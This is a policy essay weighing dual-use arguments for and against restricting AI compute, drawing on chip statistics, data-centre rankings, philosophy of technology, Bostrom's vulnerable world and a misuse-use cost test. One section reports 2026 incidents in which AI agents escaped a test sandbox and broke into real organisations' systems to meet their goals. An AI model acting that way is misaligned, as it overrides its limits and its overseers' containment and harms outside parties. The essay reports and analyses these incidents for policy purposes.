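# Restricting AI computing power: how to judge the dual-use arguments for and against

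## What dual use means, and what restricting AI compute would restrict

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialised chips, and the largest collections of them are in data centres. A hospital can use these chips to read scans and a bank can use them to spot fraud, but a criminal can rent the same chips to write malicious software. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and governments, companies and researchers have argued since then about how much further the law should go. All sides use the phrase "dual use". Some people see it as a reason to restrict the hardware, while others reply that nobody should lose a tool because somebody else might misuse it.

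### Two senses of dual use

In export law, a dual-use good is one with both civilian and military uses. A satellite navigation receiver, for example, can guide a delivery van or a missile. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on the export of arms and sensitive goods. A firm needs a licence from its government to export a controlled item. The item stays legal, and the licence requirement is meant to keep it away from particular buyers.

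Outside export law, people use the phrase more loosely, for anything that can do good or harm, whoever holds it. A kitchen knife is dual use in this sense. American rules on pathogen research come close to this wider meaning. The Centre for Future Generations notes that they cover work that might affect public health, crops, animals or the environment as well as national security, so the military need not be involved.

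It helps to know which sense of "dual use" a speaker means. In export controls, the term usually refers to an official list of items with legal duties attached. The wider sense covers most of what a hardware shop sells, so it cannot by itself be a reason to restrict anything. Someone who argues that AI chips need controls because they can do harm still has to show how much harm, and compared with what.

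AI fits the legal sense of "dual use" awkwardly. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations found that the widely accepted international lists named neither advanced AI models nor the computing hardware behind them; the American chip controls were a national measure. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, applied the term "dual-use" to general-purpose AI models, but the EU's AI Act does not. The Centre also doubted that every single chip deserves the label. Several American universities had announced that they held between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research, which is hardly a security concern. The Centre was worried about thousands of chips in one place, working on one task.

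### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at the same time. AI models work largely by multiplying and adding big tables of numbers, which is easy to divide among many small circuits. Nvidia's AI chips descend from graphics processors (GPUs), which do similar calculations to draw the images in video games. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and the Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading chips, mostly in Taiwan. A consumer GPU, a graphics card bought mainly for playing games, can also run AI models, though smaller ones.

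These chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing a very large amount of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good enough. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, after which a developer can run many copies of it at once.

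The same chip can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, so you can't tell from the hardware alone which job it is doing, though you may be able to tell from its surroundings. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short companion to the longer paper, that a group of chips serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while a group training a model typically reads data from local storage.

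A limit on large training runs would leave much of AI computing unaffected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and a combined category of research and training. In 2024, most of the compute in that combined category went to experiments, and the rest went to final training runs. A limit on the hardware itself would affect all of these uses, including answering chatbot users' questions.

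Engineers measure both jobs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. They give a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP, just as a car's speed is given in miles per hour and the length of a trip in miles. The two measures are easy to confuse, and a legal threshold makes no sense if they are.

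As of mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a five followed by 26 zeros. The AI component in a 2024 iPad Pro does about 38 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the tablet would need around 400,000 years to do the same amount of computing, assuming the model fitted into its memory, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The cluster of 25,000 chips on which OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 could do about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would still need about two years at full speed. Since the compute behind leading models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020, larger runs than Grok 4's have very likely happened already.

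### From the chip to the data centre

Engineers mount the chips in servers and stack the servers in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kilowatts. The chips sit close together because they have to exchange data very fast, and packed this closely, they produce more heat than fans can remove. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips therefore carries the heat to water, and chillers release it outdoors. Some chillers evaporate water, while others blow air over coils, which uses far less water but requires more outdoor equipment. Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup.

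An AI data centre consists of chips, racks, cooling, buildings and a power supply. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (within about 10 kilometres, as a rule of thumb), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. Analysts can find them in satellite images because the chillers are large and have to be outside.

People measure a site by its IT power or by its computing capacity in H100-equivalents. IT power is the electrical capacity that the site's computing hardware needs, excluding cooling and other overheads. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' specifications,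 and their real performance can differ.

At the end of November 2026 the five largest known sites by power were these:

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
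| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The power figures for data centers are outside estimates, and about four in five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The New Carlisle data center draws more power than the one in Abilene but has less computing capacity, because the chips differ. A law that sets its limit in megawatts could therefore cover different data centers than one that sets it in chips.

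The Epoch AI data cover 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or about 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.26 gigawatts in 2028.

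Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million dedicated AI chips by the end of 2025, a figure that excludes gamers' graphics cards. By early 2026, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, reports that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and traces 72% of the AI compute since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China.

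The five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's middle estimates. That is a little over a third of the world's stock. Most AI compute therefore served other users, and a restriction on compute in general would affect them too.

### The kinds of restriction, from mildest to strictest

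Regulators are interested in hardware because it is easier to control than software and data, which anyone can copy. A chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship and install. Proposals for controlling hardware vary widely, so people who say they favour or oppose "restricting compute" may have quite different measures in mind.

1. Reporting duties oblige AI developers or cloud providers (firms that rent out computing power) to tell a government about large uses of compute, or to enter their chips in a register.
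2. Know-your-customer checks oblige a chip seller or cloud provider to verify who its customers are, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends as a way to learn how Chinese firms get round existing rules.
3. Export licences let a government refuse to send chips, or access to them, to particular countries or buyers, as American rules do for advanced chips bound for China.
4. Duties with a compute threshold apply once a training run passes a set size, such as 10²⁶ operations, and may require the developer to test the model or report on it.
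5. Limits on what chips can do work through the hardware, for instance through chips that can connect at high speed to only a few others and so cannot join a giant training run.
6. Caps on training forbid runs above a certain size, or make them depend on the consent of several parties who share control of the "start switch".
7. A halt to building stops the construction of new AI data centres, as one moratorium bill proposes.

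The order is only rough. For the buyer it shuts out, a refused export licence is stricter than a training cap so high that nobody will reach it for years. The measures also restrict different things. A training cap stops one kind of work inside a data centre, while a halt to construction doesn't affect data centres that are already running. Some of the measures were still speculative when they were proposed. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that chips with built-in networking limits did not exist, though engineers might develop them. Describing a measure also doesn't mean supporting it. In the longer paper, Sastry and colleagues said they disagreed about which of their own mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

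### Who takes part in the argument

Chip makers want to sell to as many customers as they can, including Chinese ones. IFP, a Washington think tank, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying the company had "fired up our supply chain" to meet Chinese demand for its H200 chip. AI developers want more chips than their suppliers can deliver and enough electricity to run them. They warn that the United States could lose its race with China because of an energy shortage, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

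Many safety researchers want governments to be able to see who is training the most powerful models and to stop a dangerous run. Their concern may be misuse (a person deliberately using the system to do harm) or loss of control (the system acting against its developers' and users' intentions). Civil-liberties groups want to keep officials from watching or licensing what people compute. Heim and colleagues see promise in governing compute, but concede that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Free-market groups would rather leave the build-out of data centres to prices and contracts. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, takes a somewhat similar approach. It proposes addressing complaints about household electricity bills with better market rules and with data centres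 that cut their demand at peak hours.

People who live near data centers want protection from local harm caused by the facility itself. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report protests in many communities over electricity prices, water and the environment (*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*). These objections would apply even if nobody misused a chip, so the dual-use argument neither strengthens nor weakens them.

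Governments have several conflicting aims for AI computing power. They pay for chip factories at home and subsidise access for people outside the big technology companies, and some also try to keep the best hardware from their rivals. In the United States, supporters of restricting rivals' access mainly want to preserve a lead. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that selling three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

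## Setting out the arguments step by step

People who disagree about restricting AI chips often disagree about only a few claims, but they seldom state those claims in order in a speech or an op-ed. Numbered premises make it easier to tell which claim a piece of evidence bears on.

### The case for restriction

1. The most dangerous AI capabilities require large amounts of compute.
2. The harm from these capabilities could be grave.
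3. Society cannot stop enough of this harm later, at the point of use.
4. Governments can control large amounts of compute.
5. The good lost through a restriction is smaller than the harm avoided.

Therefore governments should restrict large amounts of compute.

The conclusion needs all five premises, including the claim that dangerous capabilities require large amounts of compute. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It ran for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and listed more than 40,000 molecules, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A limit on data centres would not have prevented this. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) discusses the case and proposes controls on access to such programs and on firms that synthesise chemicals. Anyone arguing for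 restriction therefore has to name the capability that worries them and show that producing it takes a large cluster of chips.

Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain helps clarify the claim about the point of use. It divides a misuse into stages: somebody acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the harm reaches its victims, and the authorities respond. With a fraudulent email, the developer could limit who may use the model, the mail provider could filter the message, and the police could prosecute the sender. Anderljung and Hazell see a general reason to prefer intervening at the later stages, because by then people know more about what happened. The developer often cannot tell whether a question about how to break into a network comes from a criminal or from someone whose job is to secure it.

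They make exceptions where the later measures are weak, where the harm is very large, or where an early measure can be precise. Nuclear weapons are their example of weak later measures. Defending against a nuclear strike is difficult and retaliating is dangerous, so states try to keep the weapons from spreading. They think similar reasoning partly explains the American chip controls, since the US government probably can't intervene inside China later and so restricts what China can buy.

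On control, Joe Carlsmith (2026) notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, adds that better algorithms make any compute that escapes a restriction more powerful over time.

How much compute a capability takes and whether a government can control that compute are factual questions, even if some of the facts lie in the future. The other premises mix fact and value. The probability of a mass-casualty attack is a factual question, but weighing a small chance of one against the near-certain benefit of faster medical research takes a value judgment. "Enough" also depends on a standard. A police force may be doing well enough if it catches nine in ten fraudsters, but that rate probably isn't good enough for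 bioterrorists.

### The case against restriction

1. Tools are morally neutral, and the people who misuse them are responsible for the harm.
2. Most use of AI compute is lawful.
3. The many should not lose a good because of what a few do with it.
4. Offenders will find substitutes for whatever the law takes away.

Therefore governments should leave compute alone and punish the people who misuse it.

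The claims about lawful use and substitutes are empirical. Most uses of AI compute are very probably lawful. But the size of the benefits and harms also matters, because a single attack could do more harm than thousands of ordinary conversations do good. Anderljung and Hazell therefore multiply the number of uses by their average value, and the number of misuses by their average harm.

A restriction prevents very little if offenders can switch to a slightly weaker model, but some will give up if the substitute is much worse or much harder to get. Anderljung and Hazell think it is worth reducing the number of people who can do serious harm, even when a determined few could still train their own models.

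The claim that the many should not lose a good because of the few is a value judgment, and people use it in a strict and a looser form. In the strict form, the law may never take a capability away from someone who has done nothing wrong. Few people can accept this, since it would also condemn rules that hardly anyone objects to. Anderljung and Hazell mention treaty limits on the ingredients of chemical weapons, and preset boundaries that make commercial drones hover in place. In the looser form, a government needs a strong reason before it burdens innocent people. A supporter of restriction can agree and reply that the reason is strong enough. The disagreement is then about how much the many would lose and how much harm the few would do, which is also the subject of the last premise of the case for restriction.

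### Whether tools are neutral

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argued in 2014 that technology is value-neutral. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (Boaz Miller, 2021) reconstructs Pitt's argument roughly as follows. If an object contains values in any interesting sense, people must be able to observe them in it. Nobody can observe values in an object. So objects contain no values, or contain them only in the trivial sense that everything people make reflects somebody's decisions.

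Pitt was criticizing a well-known example from Langdon Winner. In 1980 Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had built the bridges over Long Island's parkways unusually low to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport to reach the beaches. Pitt asks us to look at a drawing of such a bridge and point to the racism. The clearance and the depth of the roadbed are both numbers on the drawing, and he asks why one should count as a value and the other should not.

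Historians dispute Winner's account of Moses, but Miller accepts it for the sake of argument and makes two replies. First, an object can embody a value that nobody notices. City benches with raised bars between the seats stop homeless people from sleeping on them, and they work partly because most passers-by never think about the bars. Second, people can find the value by looking for the reason behind a feature. Under Miller's proposed test, an object embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. He also denies that such values are trivial, because concrete lasts, and on Winner's account the bridges kept buses out long after public opinion had turned against segregation.

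Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller's conclusion but finds his arguments unconvincing. Heyndels thinks Pitt goes wrong earlier, by treating a bridge as a mere physical object. People build bridges for a purpose, and historians and sociologists discover such purposes through ordinary empirical research. Heyndels also allows for harm that no designer intended, as with a camera that could track a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

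An AI chip is neutral, or very nearly so, by Miller's test. Its features make it good at multiplying large tables of numbers, and there are many reasonable justifications for wanting that. Data centres are a harder case. Heyndels thinks neutrality is much harder to defend when "technology" means a whole system, including the organisations and people who run it. A data centre that a government built to track a persecuted minority would hardly be neutral, even though the same chips would be neutral in a weather service.

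Even if Pitt is right about neutrality, a restriction could still be justified, so the dispute matters less than the slogan suggests. Miller argues that if an object is inherently evil, as the Nazi death camps were, nobody should build it, whatever good use someone might think up for it. If it is neutral, people have to weigh its likely good uses against its likely bad ones. The neutrality of AI chips would therefore rule out condemning them in principle, which hardly anyone proposes, but people would still have to weigh their likely uses to decide whether to restrict them.

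Responsibility is a separate question. Pitt worries that people will blame machines for their own choices, and Miller replies that arms dealers appeal to neutrality to escape blame for theirs. But holding one party responsible doesn't make another less responsible. American law lets cardholders challenge fraudulent charges above $50, which, as Anderljung and Hazell note, gives banks a reason to invest in security. This doesn't make the thief less guilty, and a law could likewise put duties on a cloud provider without excusing a customer who misuses its chips.

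### The dual-use dilemma

Bioethicists were working on how to weigh benefits against the risk of misuse well before the debate about AI chips. *Dual-use decision making*, an article on research ethics, traces the policy debate to 2001, when Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox. The strain killed all the mice without immunity, all the vaccinated ones and 60% of a genetically resistant breed. The work might have helped to control plagues of mice, but it might also have helped somebody to modify a related virus that infects humans.

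Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid gave an influential account of such cases in 2007. *Consent and its discontents*, an article about a British health database, credits them with the idea of a dual-use dilemma, which arises when the same research could serve good or harmful ends. A researcher with only good intentions may still face the dilemma, because other people might use the results to do harm. A regulator with the power to stop the research may face it too.

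A great deal of science would meet this definition. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, narrows it by adding a condition about risk. Someone must be considering a project likely to create or spread scientific knowledge that people could use well or badly, and the risk of bad use must be high enough to make it unclear whether the project is permissible.

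Douglas also describes a common way to avoid the problem, which he calls scientific isolationism. This is the view that scientists may make their decisions without morally appraising the likely uses of their results. A chip maker that says its customers' purposes are not its concern takes much the same position about hardware.

The dilemma is somewhat milder for compute than for knowledge, because access to rented chips can be withdrawn, while a dangerous method cannot be taken back once a scientist publishes it. A company that rents out chips can check customers first, watch for warning signs and end a contract at short notice. Regulators therefore have more choices than permitting or forbidding, which makes it harder to defend a ban by arguing that nothing less would work.

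### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would follow if the harm were far worse. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

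An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In "easy nukes", the thought experiment behind the paper, physicists discover that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery are enough. Governments might close the physics departments, but somebody would leak or rediscover the secret, and governments could not confiscate all the world's metal. Sooner or later an extortionist, or someone who merely wanted to see what would happen, would destroy a city.

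Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and the world as a whole cannot reliably solve problems that need cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

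If AI were a black ball of this kind, punishment would be a poor remedy, because it comes after the damage and doesn't deter people who expect to die. But AI compute is an imperfect match for easy nukes, which are dangerous because the ingredients are everywhere, whereas few organisations can afford a giant data centre. A capability that always needed one would be much less dangerous in Bostrom's sense. If it needed only a laptop, restricting data centres would come too late. The hypothesis best supports restricting compute in a case between these, where training the model takes an enormous cluster but anyone who gets a copy can run it cheaply. The training run would then be the last good point to intervene. Whether any AI model fits this description, and is dangerous enough, is an empirical question.

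Bostrom argues that a general ability to cope with black balls of the easy-nukes type would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. He also lists narrower precautions for biology, such as checking the backgrounds of staff at some laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA as a service instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Providing access to AI compute through cloud companies that check their customers would resemble the arrangement for DNA synthesis.

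Critics have mostly objected to the surveillance. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Cheap vaccines or protective equipment could also defeat an engineered virus, and a state that watches everybody might not use its power to protect them. He notes that almost every government pays farm subsidies, though economists have long known they are wasteful. Some of Tabarrok's readers reply that he overstates what Bostrom recommends, and that discovering an antidote isn't enough, since an attacker may need to succeed only once while the defence has to work everywhere. That seems right, but it doesn't address Tabarrok's doubt about whether governments would use their power to protect people.

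In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's. He thinks Bostrom's image of technological development as drawing balls from an urn is too crude, because new inventions build on existing ones and researchers can partly map what lies ahead. He also warns that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation can grow, because totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims. Heavy surveillance could therefore create more of the people it is meant to catch. For AI compute, this is a reason to prefer monitoring a few large facilities over monitoring everyone with a computer.

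### Weighing misuse against use

Almost any measure against misuse also hinders some good uses. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest estimating it by multiplying two ratios. The first is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the good uses. The second is the measure's effect on misuse divided by its effect on good use, which shows how well targeted the measure is. The higher the product, the better the measure looks.

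Both totals should include effects on third parties. If academics lose access to advanced models, the public loses some of the scrutiny they would have given those models. Preventing misuse can also benefit bystanders. Researchers at Microsoft and Google once estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, which would make email much less useful to everyone.

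If the product of the two ratios is greater than one, the measure prevents more harm than it destroys good. Adding the cost of running the rule gives a simple test. Restrict only if

**eM > lB + C**

M is the expected harm from misuse, e is the share of that harm the rule prevents, B is the benefit of lawful use, l is the share of that benefit the rule destroys, and C is the cost of running the rule. M, B and C have to cover the same period, say a year, and use the same unit.

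The premises of both arguments fit into this inequality. A more serious danger raises M. Substitutes lower e, as does anything that would have stopped the harm anyway, such as a good spam filter. The amount of lawful use determines B. The shares e and l depend on how many cases a rule catches and how much it reduces the harm or value of each. For example, a rule that catches 60% of misuses and halves the harm of each has an e of 0.3. If it also catches 2% of lawful uses and halves their value, l is 0.01.

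The table compares a ban with a targeted rule, using figures invented for illustration. Lawful use is worth 100 units a year, expected misuse harm is 5, and either rule costs 0.2 to run. The ban prevents half the harm but destroys 60% of the benefit (e = 0.5, l = 0.6). The targeted rule prevents 30% of the harm and destroys 1% of the benefit (e = 0.3, l = 0.01). The table also shows the results if expected misuse harm is 200.

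| Invented case | Harm prevented (eM) | Total cost (lB + C) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, M = 5 | 2.5 | 60.2 | −57.7 |
| Targeted rule, M = 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Ban, M = 200 | 100 | 60.2 | 39.8 |
| Targeted rule, M = 200 | 60 | 1.2 | 58.8 |

With M at 5, the ban fails badly and the targeted rule just passes. With M at 200, both pass, but the targeted rule does better by 19 units. Someone could then correctly show that the ban prevents more harm than it causes and still recommend the worse policy. A government therefore has to compare the available options as well as check whether each one passes the test.

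The targeted rule isn't always the better choice, however. Moving from the targeted rule to the ban prevents another 20% of the harm and costs another 59 units, so the ban is better once M exceeds 295. A person who expects catastrophe can therefore favour the ban without a logical error, and the way to argue with them is to ask why they expect so much harm. The targeted rule can also fail when M is low. With M at 5, it fails if substitutes cut e from 0.3 to 0.2.

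Using expected harm also involves an unstated choice to treat a certain loss of 200 as equal to a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 20,000. Both give an M of 200, but many reasonable people would give up more to avoid the second. The test adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Someone who holds the strict view about the innocent many will reject the test for that reason, and better estimates won't change their mind.

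### Harm without a misuser

The argument so far has concerned harm from misuse, a term Anderljung and Hazell don't apply to accidents. Arguments about AI compute also concern loss of control over an AI system and local harm from the data centre. "Punish the user, not the tool" addresses only misuse, because the other two harms can occur even when every user obeys the law.

In July 2026, two companies reported examples of AI acting outside its limits. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment with limited internet access. According to the German broadcaster DW, an AI agent got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to meet the test's goal. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, the earliest in April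 (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed the break-ins.

Neither company reported that anyone had set out to harm these organisations. Anthropic had given its models a fictional scenario and told them to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, but the models went after real targets. Kok Tin Gan, a security specialist whom Chan quotes, said that people should not be surprised when an AI that decides for itself how to reach a goal takes steps they never intended. These incidents were a fairly mild form of loss of control, since the models were pursuing a task they had been given, but there was still no misuser to punish.

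But there was a developer, and a government can hold a developer responsible without restricting chips. The European Union has begun to look into this. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that European Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in contact with both companies. In October the Commission asked both for more information. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January, but the Commission itself confirmed only the requests for information. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address the risk of AI acting outside human control. The Act exempts research activities, but Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count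 as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The incidents are good evidence that AI can cause harm without anyone misusing it, but much weaker evidence for limiting compute, because better-sealed test environments might have prevented them and been far less burdensome than such limits. The argument from loss of control is stronger for future systems that nobody could contain. Carlsmith argues that if humanity's survival ever depended on slowing AI down, refusing to do so would amount to a plan to die. He is less sure how to slow it down, and worries that international limits could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage.

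A rule aimed at loss of control would also need a different target from one aimed at misuse. To prevent misuse, a cloud provider can try to tell honest customers from criminals. But an honest customer may train a model that is itself dangerous, and checking identities will not help much with that. The rule would have to identify dangerous training runs or unsafe tests instead.

Local harm needs different remedies again, such as limits on noise, because a law on who may rent a data centre's chips would not reduce the noise it makes.

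## Testing comparisons with hammers, electricity and uranium

In public, people seldom argue about compute with explicit premises or inequalities. They compare an AI chip to a hammer or to enriched uranium and leave the rest of the argument unstated. A forum post, *analogy bank for ai safety*, spells out the argument behind a comparison with cigarettes. Governments regulate cigarettes, which may do more harm than good, and AI may also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. This argument works only if AI and cigarettes are "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways", and people mostly disagree about which ways are relevant.

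### Four questions to ask of a comparison

1. Which property of the familiar thing carries the conclusion? Anyone may own a hammer because one hammer can do only limited damage, nearly all its uses are innocent, and a murderer without one could pick up a brick.
2. Does the thing to be restricted have that property? This is usually a factual question, and the comparison itself can't answer it.
3. Does the comparison use the same units? A statement that is true of one chip may be false of a hundred thousand connected chips.
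4. Would the same argument also justify restricting, or freeing, something that nobody would? If so, it is too broad, and whoever makes it has to narrow the premise.

The comparison with cigarettes is a weak argument for restricting AI chips. Cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, which is a large part of why governments tax them and limit their advertising. Nobody says this of AI chips. If the argument is only that something may do more harm than good, it also applies to alcohol, social media and some new roads. Governments may still have good reasons to regulate AI that don't depend on this comparison.

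### The dispute over chip sales to China

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticised the American decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO says NVIDIA is essentially selling nukes to North Korea* reports that he compared the decision with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea "and bragging that Boeing made the casings".

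With his joke about the casings, Amodei is answering the commercial argument that America gains when the rest of the world runs on American hardware. He argues that this gain is trivial if the product is dangerous enough. That is true of nuclear weapons, which no sensible government would sell to North Korea at any price. But the comparison assumes that chips are also dangerous enough, which the other side denies.

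Comparing chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea skips several steps. A nuclear weapon is a finished product with one use. A chip buyer needs electricity, data, engineers and months of work to produce a model, and someone must then use that model for an attack. Most chip buyers never do this. The choice of North Korea also matters, because China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and has a large computing industry of its own. One warhead can cause a catastrophe by itself, while the harm from chip sales would depend on how many chips the buyer could use.

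In *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's chief executive that spring, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tried a closer comparison, between compute and enriched uranium. Enriched uranium has good and bad uses, and Patel said "we" don't want to send it to other countries. He said he was playing devil's advocate and was unsure whether selling chips to China was good. He argued that with more chips, a rival could sooner train a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced and which had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. The rival could also run more copies of it, and a million AI hackers, he argued, are more dangerous than a thousand.

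AI chips are better compared to enriched uranium than to a weapon. Both have peaceful uses, both take further work to turn into something dangerous, and the amount matters for both.

But Patel was wrong about the trade in uranium. Suppliers regularly ship enriched uranium across borders as reactor fuel, under international safeguards. This fuel typically contains 3 to 5% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, whereas weapons usually need about 90%. The uranium comparison therefore supports selling some grades to some buyers on conditions, rather than refusing to sell. Uranium also differs from compute because a nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount, which physicists can calculate. Nobody has found a similar quantity of compute at which a model becomes a weapon. Patel made a similar point later in the interview when he said his argument did not depend on a threshold, since any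 extra compute helps.

Jensen Huang called the uranium comparison "lousy". In a guest lecture at Stanford, he was equally dismissive of the comparison with atomic bombs. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own family, but he doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody (from Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). He gave Patel a lower figure of several hundred million GPUs. At either figure, a law that treated gaming cards like warheads would be absurd.

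The number of people who own a chip doesn't show whether chips are safe in large numbers. The dispute is over data-centre chips, which buyers connect by the tens of thousands, and things that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. A bag of ammonium nitrate fertiliser is safe enough in a garden shed, but in 2020 about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate in one warehouse exploded, wrecking the port of Beirut and killing more than 200 people. Anyone who claims that chips are like fertiliser in this respect still needs evidence.

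One reader of the Tom's Hardware article commented that a single GPU is more like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory. Taken literally, that means 100,000 GPUs make one factory, and a 100-megawatt data centre holds roughly that many chips. Another reader worried that fear of what large clusters can do would lead to limits on the cards ordinary people may buy. That inference would be the opposite of Huang's and just as bad.

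Huang also told Patel that the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory chips and electricity. This is a fair test, and Patel's argument in its simplest form fails it, because if governments should withhold anything that helps to train a dangerous model, they should withhold electricity. Patel answered that the United States already restricts exports of the technology for making the most advanced memory chips, so one of the consequences Huang presented as absurd was already partly law.

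The premise needs to be narrower still to account for electricity. Perhaps governments should withhold an input only if it is specialised enough for the restriction to fall mainly on the dangerous use. Power stations supply hospitals, trains and street lamps, so cutting off a country's electricity would do enormous damage to lawful life and relatively little to AI in particular. AI chips are much more specialised, but hospitals use them too, and how much hospitals would lose depends on how the restriction is written.

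Huang's other objection was that China can make AI chips itself. How well Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's is a factual question, but domestic production distinguishes chips from uranium less than the objection suggests. North Korea enriches its own uranium, and nobody treats that as a reason for other countries to sell it more. A buyer's own production matters because it reduces what a refusal to sell achieves, perhaps to a short delay.

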